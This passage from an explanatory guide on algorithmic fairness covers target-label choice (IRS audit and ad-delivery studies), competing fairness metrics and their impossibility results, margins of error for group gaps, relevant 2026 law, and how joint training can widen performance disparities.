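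4. Retrain the model on the alternatives and change nothing else.
5. Compare whom each version selects for the same number of places, and how well it finds each of the outcomes on the list.

If no label comes close enough to the ideal outcome, the *Playbook* advises collecting new data or suspending the algorithm.

### Which tax errors to look for

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate that the IRS nevertheless audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Their main analysis covers about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits, and they found similar gaps in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

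The researchers had to infer race too. They used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood, and assumed that these three clues are independent among people of the same race. Bayes' rule then gives

P(Black | clues) ∝ P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(neighbourhood | Black) × P(Black).

They calculated the same product for non-Black taxpayers and scaled the two results to add up to 1. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12% of taxpayers are Black. One person's first name is three times as common among Black taxpayers as among others, their surname is twice as common, and Black taxpayers are four times as likely as others to live in that person's neighbourhood. The odds that this person is Black are 0.12/0.88 × 3 × 2 × 4, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77%.

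Elzayn and colleagues turned these probabilities into audit rates in two ways. The probabilistic method splits each return between the groups, so the person above would count as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This tends to understate the gap because it blurs the groups together. It gave audit rates of 1.24% and 0.43%, a ratio of 2.9. The linear method fits a straight line relating audits to the probability of being Black, then takes the rates where that probability is zero and one. It tends to overstate the gap, because names and neighbourhoods may be related to audits for other reasons, such as income. It gave the ratio of 4.7. If one method understates the gap and the other overstates it, the true ratio lies between the two estimates. The researchers confirmed this using data on about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers whose race they knew from voter records.

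Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audits EITC claimants more often than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. But the IRS also audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Differences in how much tax people underreported did not explain this, since Black claimants had a higher audit rate at every level of underreporting.

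The explanation was largely that the IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claimants aims to detect overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. Taxpayers can also underreport tax by hiding income, but the programme gives this less weight. Overclaimed credits are therefore an incomplete proxy for total underreporting, of the kind the theory in the previous section describes.

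To test other objectives, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, which included people the IRS had not suspected. They ranked the EITC claimants in four ways and selected the top 1.45% each time, about the IRS's actual audit rate for this group. Two rankings used the amounts the audits had found, and two used a model's predictions. The audit rates below come from the probabilistic method.

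| Ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

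Overclaimed credits often result from mistakes about children. A claimant must be related to the child and live with them for more than half the year, so people can't claim an unmarried partner's child. These errors were more common on Black taxpayers' returns, which Elzayn and colleagues link partly to differences in marriage rates. People can hide any amount of income but can overclaim only up to the maximum credit. The largest sums came from people with substantial business income who reported so little of it that they appeared to qualify for the credit. These people were disproportionately non-Black.

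Changing the objective reversed the gap in audit rates rather than closing it. When audits were selected by predicted total underreporting, other claimants were nearly four times as likely as Black claimants to face one. The change therefore can't be justified by parity, only by the agency finding more unpaid tax and by the fact that Congress does not require it to put overclaimed credits first.

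The objective was also only part of the cause. Ranking by actual overclaims gave a gap of 1.08 percentage points, while ranking by predicted overclaims gave 1.75, so prediction errors must have added the other 0.67 points.

The new objective would make audits more expensive on average. An audit costs the IRS an average of $369.70 if the return has substantial business income and $23.09 if it does not. Returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% of audits to 93%, which by these averages would raise the average cost of an audit from about $33 to about $345. The average audit would also find about $4,200 more in underreported tax, so the change would more than pay for itself. But the IRS has a limited number of examiners, so it would probably have to conduct fewer audits at first. It has announced plans to study whether it could check more business income by post, which would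 be cheaper.

These simulations don't reproduce the IRS's system, whose details are confidential. They also leave out other aims of auditing, such as deterring cheating.

### Whether tax is misreported, or how much

An agency that decides to look for all underreported tax can still define the label in more than one way. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used the same random audits to compare models that predict whether someone has underreported by more than $200 with models that predict the amount. They were concerned with fairness between income groups. Misreporting becomes more common as income rises, and the amounts are largest in the top tenth. Yet in the years after 2010, the IRS audited people with incomes of roughly $6,700 to $26,000 at higher rates than the income groups above them.

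The choice of label affects how a model ranks taxpayers. Suppose one taxpayer has a 95% chance of owing another $500 and a second has a 50% chance of owing another $20,000. A model that predicts whether tax is misreported ranks the first taxpayer higher, while a model that predicts the amount ranks the second higher, because the expected amounts are $475 and $10,000.

Black and colleagues used each model to select the same number of audits, about 1.1 million, or 0.644% of taxpayers. Linear discriminant analysis is a simple method similar to the one the IRS has traditionally used. The random forest and gradient boosting models, which combine many decision trees, are more flexible.

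| Model | Predicts | Revenue | Audits finding no significant error | Who gets audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether | $6.07bn | 12.8% | Roughly more as income rises |
| Random forest | Whether | $3.05bn | 3.5% | Lower-middle and middle incomes, nobody in the top fifth |
| Gradient boosting | Whether | $4.05bn | 4.2% | Mostly the middle, few in the top fifth |
| Random forest | How much | $10.22bn | 23.3% | Nearly always more as income rises |
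| Gradient boosting | How much | $10.20bn | 20.0% | Nearly always more as income rises |

Among the models that predicted whether tax was misreported, the more flexible ones were better at avoiding audits of honest taxpayers, but they raised less money and moved audits away from the rich. High earners' misreporting is harder to predict, so the most confident predictions were about people with lower incomes. Training the random forest to predict the amount misreported instead more than tripled its revenue.

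Fairness constraints worked less well than changing the label. When the researchers required the original random forest to have equal audit rates across income groups, revenue fell to $2.75 billion. When they required it to catch the same share of misreporters in each group, revenue fell to $0.69 billion, and the model still selected too few people at the top. Requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises reduced revenue by only $50 million, but it gave everyone from the fourth income decile upwards the same rate.

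The improvement would also mean auditing more honest taxpayers. Based on each model's share of audits that find no significant error, 1.1 million audits would include about 39,000 fruitless ones with the random forest that predicts whether tax is misreported, and about 262,000 with the one that predicts the amount.

The gain in revenue also depends on the budget. The audits chosen by the models that predict amounts would cost about $500 million, four times what the researchers estimate the IRS spent. When they limited spending to $125 million and selected audits from the top of each random forest's ranking until the budget was used up, predicting the amount raised $2.2 billion and predicting whether tax was misreported raised $3.7 billion. Selecting the audits with the highest return per dollar raised far more, but almost all of those audits were of people with lower incomes, whichever of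 the two the model predicted. Audits of people in the top tenth by income can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. This difference is partly the IRS's own choice, since it audits many poorer people by post and treats a failure to reply as an admission of error.

### Paying to reach people

Cost can create a gap even when nobody is trying to predict what people deserve. In *Algorithmic Bias? An Empirical Study of Apparent Gender-Based Discrimination*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advertisement for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, addressed to men and women over 18 in 191 countries. Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women, and the gap was especially large among people in their prime working years.

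An automatic auction decides which advertisement each user sees, taking into account how much each advertiser will pay for a click and how likely the user is to respond. Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, so the algorithm probably didn't show it to fewer women because it had learned that they ignored it. The gap was not due to a shortage of women on the platform, and it was unrelated to women's education, employment or general inequality in each country.

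The higher price of reaching women fitted the evidence better. Advertisers generally pay more for women's attention than for men's, particularly in the age group where the gap was widest. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest this is because women make many household purchases, and data from an online retailer showed that women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely to buy. An algorithm that gets the most from a fixed bid will then show the careers advertisement to more men, because shops bid more to reach women. The researchers could not observe the auction, so they inferred this from prices and from ruling out the alternatives. Similar campaigns on three other platforms also reached more men.

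The objective here was cost-effectiveness and did not include equal reach. Publishing the code would probably have revealed only an algorithm that minimises advertisers' costs. The researchers tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, but the platform rejected these campaigns because US law prohibits aiming a job advertisement at one gender. The researchers propose that platforms give advertisers an option to reach groups equally. Tucker says in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* that the same problem would affect advertisements for housing, insurance and banking jobs.

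### When nobody has measured the ideal outcome

The hospital had medical records to compare with its bills, and the IRS audits some people at random, but most teams don't have data this good. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that people often make decisions with an outcome in mind that no dataset records directly, such as a candidate's future job performance. Other labels are subjective, like those in Amsterdam's welfare model.

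Records also show only what happened after the decision actually made. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a patient's later health partly reflects the treatment they received. Even a label that seems closer to the ideal can share some of the faults of the one it replaces. For example, a count of diagnoses depends on people seeing a doctor, so it may miss illness among those with poor access to care.

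Teams that have to use a proxy often try to compensate by giving the model more information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that the extra information can make the model's predictions of the true outcome worse. One of their examples is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two people each have four past arrests. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and for a tenth in the second's, so the first person has committed about 8 offences and the second about 40. If both counts move halfway towards an average of 20 in the next period, the two will commit 14 and 30 offences, and police will arrest them 7 and 3 times. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, who commits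 fewer than half as many offences. A model that uses only the number of past arrests would give both the same score, which is less misleading about how much each person offends.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for when an extra predictor does harm. Consider a model that predicts the proxy as well as its inputs allow. It follows from their proof that adding a predictor changes its mean squared error on the true outcome by

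V − 2C.

V is the average variance that the new predictor introduces into the scores of people who are otherwise alike. C is the average covariance, among those same people, between the new scores and the true outcome. The new predictor reduces the error in predicting the true outcome only if C is more than half of V. If C is zero or negative, as in the policing example, the predictor increases that error. The new scores' covariance with the proxy equals V, so the error in predicting the proxy falls and the team sees an improvement. More information helps predict the true outcome if the proxy differs from it only by random noise that is unrelated to the predictors.

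They tested the idea on records of 25,918 felony arrests. The records included later arrests but not later offences, so they simulated the offences under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood gave better predictions of offending if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record. Including it gave better predictions if those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. Arrest data alone can't show which assumption is true.

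They also used a synthetic version of the data from the health-cost study, which let them measure later illness. Both of their models predicted costs, one using 150 predictors and the other using 128, without demographic details or past spending. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and enrolled more Black patients. A team that has only a proxy could therefore measure the true outcome for a small sample of people. Even if the sample is too small to train a model, it may be large enough to show which predictors to leave out.

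## Choosing and measuring the fairness objectives

A team with a sound target label still has to decide what would make its model fair. It can weigh fairness against accuracy or revenue only if it can quantify each.

### Four common objectives

In the table, a "flag" is a positive prediction, whether it leads to something good (a place in a programme) or bad (a longer sentence).

| Objective | What the team aims for | Whom it protects |
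|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The model flags the same share of every group | Groups that past decisions have shut out |
| Equalised odds | Every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate | People whose actual outcome the model gets wrong |
| Predictive parity | Every group has the same false discovery rate | People who would suffer if a flag meant less for their group |
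| Worst-group error | The highest error rate of any group is as low as possible | The group the model serves worst |

Equal selection rates, also known as demographic or statistical parity, do not depend on who turns out to have the predicted outcome. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers them well suited to hiring and admissions, where an organisation may want, or be legally required, to take an equal proportion of each group, but hard to justify for predicting crime. They can also force errors on a model that would otherwise make none. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in group A, where the base rate is 50%, and 1,000 in group B, where it is 20%. If it has to flag 350 people in each group, then even with perfect information it would miss 150 people in A and wrongly flag 150 in B. A team might accept these errors if it distrusts the recorded outcomes.

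Critics of COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, judged it by equalised odds, while its defenders judged it by predictive parity. Journalists at ProPublica studied its scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black people as low risk about half as often as white people. ProPublica's standard amounts to equalised odds, under which people who will not reoffend should have the same risk of a wrong label whatever their race.

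Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Black and white defendants it rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate. Without this property, a judge would have to interpret the same rating differently depending on the defendant's race.

Other critics of ProPublica's analysis defended COMPAS with a related standard called calibration, which requires people with the same score to have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. Chouldechova notes that calibration is a widely accepted standard in educational and psychological testing. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration does not depend on a cut-off. It therefore suits cases where an official sees the score and decides without a fixed rule. The *Playbook*'s test for a bad label is a calibration check that uses the ideal outcome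 instead of the recorded one.

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose a tool flags everyone with a score of 0.6 or 0.9, and both scores are accurate. Half of the people flagged in group A have a score of 0.9, but only a tenth of those flagged in group B do. Then 75% of the people flagged in group A will have the outcome, compared with 63% in group B.

Worst-group error is the only one of the four objectives that does not require equality. A team can often equalise a measure by making the model worse for the group it serves best, which helps nobody. Worst-group error falls only if the model gets better for the group with the highest error rate. The case for it resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. However, one group's outcomes may be harder to predict, in which case the figure can stay high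 whatever the team does. It also does not measure how well the model works for the other groups.

### Why the objectives conflict

ProPublica's and Northpointe's numbers were both correct. Chouldechova showed that COMPAS could not have passed both tests, given how often each group reoffended in the data. Her argument uses precision and the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (one minus the false discovery rate), and the miss rate is the false negative rate.

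In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome. The model correctly flags all of them except those it misses, so it has pN × (1 − miss rate) true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − precision)/precision false positives. At a precision of 80%, for example, there is one false positive for every four true positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome gives the false positive rate:

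FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, their false positive rates can differ only if p differs. If p does differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless both are zero.

If precision is 80% and the miss rate is 20% in both groups, the false positive rate must be 20% in group A (1 × 0.25 × 0.8) and 5% in group B (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8). The table compares this model with one that has equalised odds and the same miss rate.

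| | Predictive parity: A | Predictive parity: B | Equalised odds: A | Equalised odds: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 20% | 11% | 33% |
| False positive share | 10% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
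| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 45% | 24% |
| Error rate | 20% | 8% | 15% | 12% |

Under predictive parity, people without the outcome are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. Under equalised odds, a flag is three times as likely to be wrong in group B as in group A. The false positive share, which Amsterdam chose for its welfare model, is higher for group A under predictive parity and for group B under equalised odds.

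In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If COMPAS had had the same precision and miss rate for both groups, then by the formula its false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Some critics said that ProPublica's cut-off for "high risk", 4, was too low and that 7 was more suitable, but Chouldechova found a substantial gap in error rates at 7 as well.

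Changing the cut-off, or abandoning cut-offs altogether, does not avoid the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. Suppose a score is calibrated in the strict sense that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, and so on. The average score in a group then equals its base rate. If h is the average score of people who have the outcome and l is the average score of those who do not, then

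p × h + (1 − p) × l = p, and so l = p/(1 − p) × (1 − h).

At a base rate of 50%, l equals 1 − h. At 20%, l equals (1 − h)/4. The same h and l can satisfy both equations only if h is 1 and l is 0, which means the model gives everyone with the outcome a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

The conflict therefore disappears if the groups have the same base rate or if prediction is perfect. For flags rather than scores, it is enough that the model never flags anyone wrongly, since a precision of 100% makes the false positive rate zero in every group.

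These results rule out exact equality on every measure at once, but a team can still improve all the measures together. If more informative features raised precision to 90% and cut the miss rate to 10% in both groups, the false positive rates would fall from 20% and 5% to 10% and 2.5%, halving the gap. The conflict between measures is also small when base rates are close. With base rates of 21% and 20%, and precision and miss rates at their original values, the false positive rates would be 5.3% and 5%.

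Base rates come from recorded outcomes, so a poor label, such as arrests used as a proxy for crime, may cause part of the apparent conflict between fairness measures. A team should therefore test its label before concluding that it has to choose between them.

### Which measure fits which decision

What happens to people after the model flags them is the best guide to which measure matters. Chouldechova analyses a simple sentencing policy in which high-risk defendants get a longer term and low-risk defendants a shorter one. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is

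(longer term − shorter term) × (FPR in group A − FPR in group B).

Suppose defendants classified as dangerous serve 24 months and the others serve 12. If the false positive rate is 20% in group A and 5% in group B, harmless defendants in group A will serve 1.8 months more on average than harmless defendants in group B. There is a strong case for equalising false positive rates in this kind of system.

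If flagged people get help, missing someone who needs it usually does more harm than flagging someone who doesn't, so the miss rate matters more. For this reason, Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall, which is one minus the miss rate. If a judge or doctor has to interpret each flag, predictive parity or calibration is a better choice, because the flag should mean the same thing for everyone.

Chouldechova adds that a team can apply any of these measures to people who are alike in some relevant way, such as defendants with the same number of previous convictions. This can show whether a gap persists between comparable people, but it can also hide a gap if prejudice affected the convictions.

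A team should choose its fairness measure before it compares models, because there are so many measures that almost any model looks fair on at least one. The team should still report the other measures, since a model that does well on the chosen one may have become much worse on another.

### Measuring the gaps

The team next has to decide which groups to measure. It has to include combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together, because measuring each characteristic separately can hide a gap. Suppose a model is wrong for 30% of Black women and white men but only 10% of white women and Black men. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 20% for women, men, Black people and white people, so a report that breaks down errors by sex and by race separately would show no gap.

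It should then report each group's result separately, along with the number of people it is based on. The overall average can stay the same while the model gets worse for some groups, as sometimes happens when developers compress a model.

Each result also needs a margin of error, because the test records are only a sample of the people the model will affect. If the model is right for a share Y of the n people tested in a group, the usual 95% margin is

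1.96 × √(Y × (1 − Y)/n).

For an accuracy of 85% in a group of 100, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 7 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. Halving the margin would take four times as many people.

For error rates, n is the number of people in the denominator, which may be much smaller than the group. If the base rate in a group of 100 is 20%, the miss rate is calculated from 20 people, and a miss rate of 20% has a margin of nearly 18 points. The formula is also unreliable for very small groups. If a model happens to be right about all five members of a group, the formula gives a margin of zero.

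The uncertainty in an accuracy gap combines the uncertainty in both groups' accuracy. Model 2 in the first section was right for 90% of 900 people in group A and 85% of 100 people in group B. Its gap of 5 points has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true gap might be zero or as large as 12. Model 1's gap of 35 points has a margin of about 10, which leaves no serious doubt that it does worse for group B.

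### Why small groups make gaps look larger

Random error tends to make the accuracy gaps between groups look larger than they are, even though it raises a group's measured accuracy as often as it lowers it. Suppose a model is right for exactly 85% of people in each of two groups, and a team tests it on 100 people from each. The two results will differ by about 4 points on average, although the true gap is zero. The errors don't cancel out because the size of the gap is counted regardless of which group scores higher.

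*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways of summarising differences between many groups, including the difference between the best and worst results, the average distance from the mean, and the variance. All six overstated the true differences. One set of simulations divided 5,000 people into equal groups, with the number of groups ranging from 5 to 150. The overstatement grew as the number of groups increased and each group contained fewer people.

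This can mislead a team into imposing a fairness constraint that makes the model worse for everyone, in order to close a gap that does not exist. It can also lead the team to misjudge which characteristic matters most. If a model's accuracy varied equally across 15 age groups and 40 languages, and the same number of people were spread evenly over each set, the differences between languages would look larger because there are more languages than age groups.

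The worst-group error is especially vulnerable to chance, because the group with the worst result is often one whose error happened to be higher in the sample than it is in general. A team can guard against this by measuring that group's error again on new records.

For the variance, Lum and colleagues could calculate the exaggeration exactly. On average, the variance of the measured results equals the true variance between groups plus the average sampling variance of the groups' results. Their correction, which statisticians have used in other settings since 1954, subtracts the second part:

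corrected variance = measured variance − average of Y × (1 − Y)/n over the groups.

If the result is negative, they set it to zero. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90%, 86%, 84% and 80% in four groups of 100 people. The variance is 17.3 squared percentage points, and the average sampling variance is 12.6. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 4.7, so the standard deviation falls from 4.2 points to 2.2, and about half of the apparent spread was probably noise.

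A common way to put a margin of error on the corrected figure is the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the test records and recalculates the result each time. The original records already contain sampling error, and each redraw adds about as much again, so one correction isn't enough. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator subtracts roughly twice the sampling variance from each recalculated result.

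They tested it on 100 simulated groups and checked how often a 95% interval contained the true variance. When all the groups had the same true accuracy, the uncorrected and singly corrected intervals never contained it, while the double-corrected ones did more than 99% of the time. When the groups' true accuracies differed, the uncorrected intervals contained the true variance 10% to 15% of the time, the singly corrected ones 60% to 68%, and the double-corrected ones 93% to 95%.

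The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right for 87.3% of the test set. Some groups in that set were tiny, such as the oldest age group, which had about 15 people (0.1%). Without the correction, the model's recall appeared to differ clearly between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero, so the data could not rule out equal recall.

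That is weak evidence of fairness, because the same intervals also allow for real differences. Leaving small groups out would make the figures tidier, but Lum and colleagues warn that it could further marginalise people already at a disadvantage. It is better to test more people from those groups or combine records from several years. The corrected variance doesn't show which group does badly, so it can only supplement the separate results for each group.

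### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main rules in Europe and the United States rarely specify which measure a team should equalise. The EU AI Act's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or lending, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps against them, but it does not specify a fairness measure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for such systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the Act's *Article 4a*, which already applies, AI developers and deployers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and no other data would do. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers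 to publish a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no maximum gap. In December 2025, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The federal Civil Rights Act still protects workers from hiring practices that have an unjustified disparate impact, according to Burrows (2026) in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. But Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the Justice Department now considers the federal guidelines on such practices unconstitutional and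 would limit liability to practices that suggest intentional discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which issued the guidelines, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

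## Checking whether ordinary training widened the gap

Once a team has measured a gap too large to be due to chance, it needs to find the cause. The labels may be poor, the affected group may have too few records, or the features may be less informative about its members. Ordinary training can also widen a gap beyond what these problems would produce. A team can test for this with the data it already has, and the remedy may be as simple as training for longer.

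### Why an average favours the larger group

With two groups, A and B, the average loss over all training examples is

L = (n_A/n) × L_A + (n_B/n) × L_B,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of examples, n is their total, and L_A and L_B are the groups' own average losses. If 90% of the examples come from A, one point of error in A counts as much as nine in B, as it did when the team in the first section chose model 1. Here the weights affect every adjustment the computer makes during training.

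Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, illustrate the effect with a model that has only one adjustable number, x. Suppose the best value of x is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and the penalty is the squared distance from the best value. With a 90/10 split, the loss is

0.9 × x² + 0.1 × (x − 1)²,

which is lowest at x = 0.1. The penalty is then 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B. With groups of equal size, x would be 0.5 and each group would have a penalty of 0.25.

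The groups conflict because the model has to use one number for both. If it had a separate number for each group, training could bring both penalties to zero, whatever the groups' sizes. So if one model can fit everyone and trains for long enough, group size need not affect how well it finally fits the training data.

Group size matters more when a model is too simple to fit both groups or when the groups need different rules. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) shows that in theory the best separate classifiers do at least as well for the worst-off group as the best shared one. In practice, a separate classifier for a small group may do worse, because it has fewer examples to learn from. A pattern found in 2% of people would appear about 18 times in 900 records from A but only about twice in 100 records from B, which is too few for even a very flexible model to learn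 much from.

Training time matters too, because a model usually fits the smaller group later. Suppose, as a simplified case, that each adjustment removes 9% of A's remaining error and 1% of B's, in proportion to the groups' sizes. After 25 adjustments, the model has removed about 90% of A's original error but only 22% of B's. It needs 230 adjustments to remove 90% of B's. Developers often stop training early to prevent a model from memorising its examples. If they decide when to stop based on the overall loss, they may stop before the model has learned much about B.

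Bachoc and colleagues measured this delay on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each of ten classes. They kept between 1% and 80% of the images in one class and all the images in the others. They recorded when a model reached 90% accuracy overall and when it reached 90% on the rare class. The table shows the extra training time for the rare class in three of the seven networks they tested.

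| Images kept in the rare class | MobileNetV2 (0.5 million weights) | ResNet-18 (11 million) | ResNet-101 (42 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450% | 292% | 145% |
| 10% | 275% | 164% | 90% |
| 30% | 166% | 113% | 64% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A delay of 292% means that if the model took 10 passes through the data to reach 90% overall, it took about 39 to reach 90% for the rare class. Larger networks generally had shorter delays, and there was no delay when the class was nearly as big as the others. But class size alone does not determine the delay. It was 416% for high-income women in the Adult dataset and only 45% for bluish pictures in a set of satellite images, though each group made up about 3% of its data.

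Most of these results are on training examples, so they show how long a model takes to fit a small group rather than how well it then does on new people. The rare class in CIFAR-10 also had its own label, so part of the delay in learning it may come from the label being rare. A model can reach high overall accuracy at first without ever predicting a rare label.

### Groups of equal size

Balancing the groups removes the effect of size, but training can still favour one of them. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes how this happens in language models. A model can often predict the next word by recognising a familiar phrase, which lowers its loss even if it has learned nothing about the meaning.

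If simple patterns work well for one group and badly for another, a model may become accurate for the first group at the other's expense. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested this with photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset. Telling flowers from aquatic mammals was easy for the model ResNet-18, and telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores was hard. Bell and Sagun used the first pair as an easy group and the second as a hard group, with equal numbers of images, and combined them into one task with two possible answers.

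The network eventually classified every training image correctly in both groups, but on new images the gap between the groups was larger than when Bell and Sagun trained a separate network for each pair. A model can therefore classify everyone in its training data correctly and still widen the gap among new people.

They also found that inspecting the images did not reveal which pairs would be hard. A measure of how far apart the classes were in the data explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty, and the order of difficulty differed between types of model. A team therefore has to train models to find out whether it has this problem.

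### Training the groups apart and together

Bell and Sagun's comparison can serve as a general test:

1. Take the same number of records from each group, if possible with the same mix of labels, and keep some for testing.
2. Train one model on group A alone and another on group B alone, and test each on new records from its own group. Repeat this with several random starting points and average the results. The difference in accuracy is the separate gap.
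3. Train the same type of model on both groups together, again several times, and measure its accuracy for each group. The difference is the joint gap.
4. Divide the joint gap by the separate gap. A result above 1 means that training the groups together widened the gap, and a result below 1 means that it narrowed it.

Here is an example with invented figures:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
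| Separate models | 92% | 85% | 7 points |
| Joint model | 93% | 79% | 14 points |

The factor is 14/7, or 2. Group B is harder for this type of model even when it is trained on B alone, which accounts for 7 points of the gap. The other 7 appeared when one model was trained on both groups. The team should report all four accuracies, because the factor would also be 2 if the joint model were right for 99% of A and 85% of B. In that case, joint training would have helped A without hurting B.

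Bell and Sagun calculated the factor from 30 combinations of CIFAR-100 classes. It was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much simpler network. The simpler models were inaccurate for every group, however, so the lower factor is a poor reason to prefer LeNet. Making ResNet-18 wider lowered its factor almost to 1. During training, the factor rose to about 1.2 early on and then settled slightly above 1, so stopping early could leave a larger gap. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made almost no difference, but a penalty on how sharply the output responds to changes in the image brought the factor below 1 at every setting they tried.

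They also ran the test on FairFace, a set of photographs labeled by annotators with each person's apparent age and race. They gave every racial group the same number of images and the same mix of ages, then trained ResNet-18 to sort faces into nine age brackets. The joint gap was larger than the separate gap in all but one of the comparisons between Black-annotated faces and another group. In comparisons between white-annotated faces and another group, it was always smaller. A single overall factor would have hidden this difference, so a team should calculate the factor for each pair of groups.

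Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from around the world, along with each household's income. Joint training widened the gap between the poorest quarter of households and every other quarter, while the gaps between the richest quarter and the middle two narrowed slightly. This experiment was less tightly controlled because Bell and Sagun had too few photographs to give each quarter the same mix of objects.

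Equal numbers of faces from each group may not be the best balance for a particular model. When Bell and Sagun gave the FairFace model about 1.6 times as many Black-annotated faces as faces from each other group, the gaps shrank considerably. Showing the model the existing Black-annotated faces twice as often also narrowed the gaps, but by less.

### Limits of the test

The factor is unreliable when the gap with separate models is small. If that gap is 1 point and the gap with a joint model is 3 points, the factor is 3, but sampling error could easily account for both gaps. A team should calculate a margin of error for each gap and look at the change in points as well as the factor.

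The joint model also trains on twice as many records as each separate one. A team can train another joint model on half of each group's records to check whether the extra data affects the result. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the separate networks were more accurate on average despite having less data, so Bell and Sagun concluded that the amount of data had not caused the larger gap.

Using equal numbers of records from each group isolates the effect of difficulty but hides the effect of group size. The team can repeat the test with the groups at their real sizes, but B's separate model may then do badly only because it has so few records.

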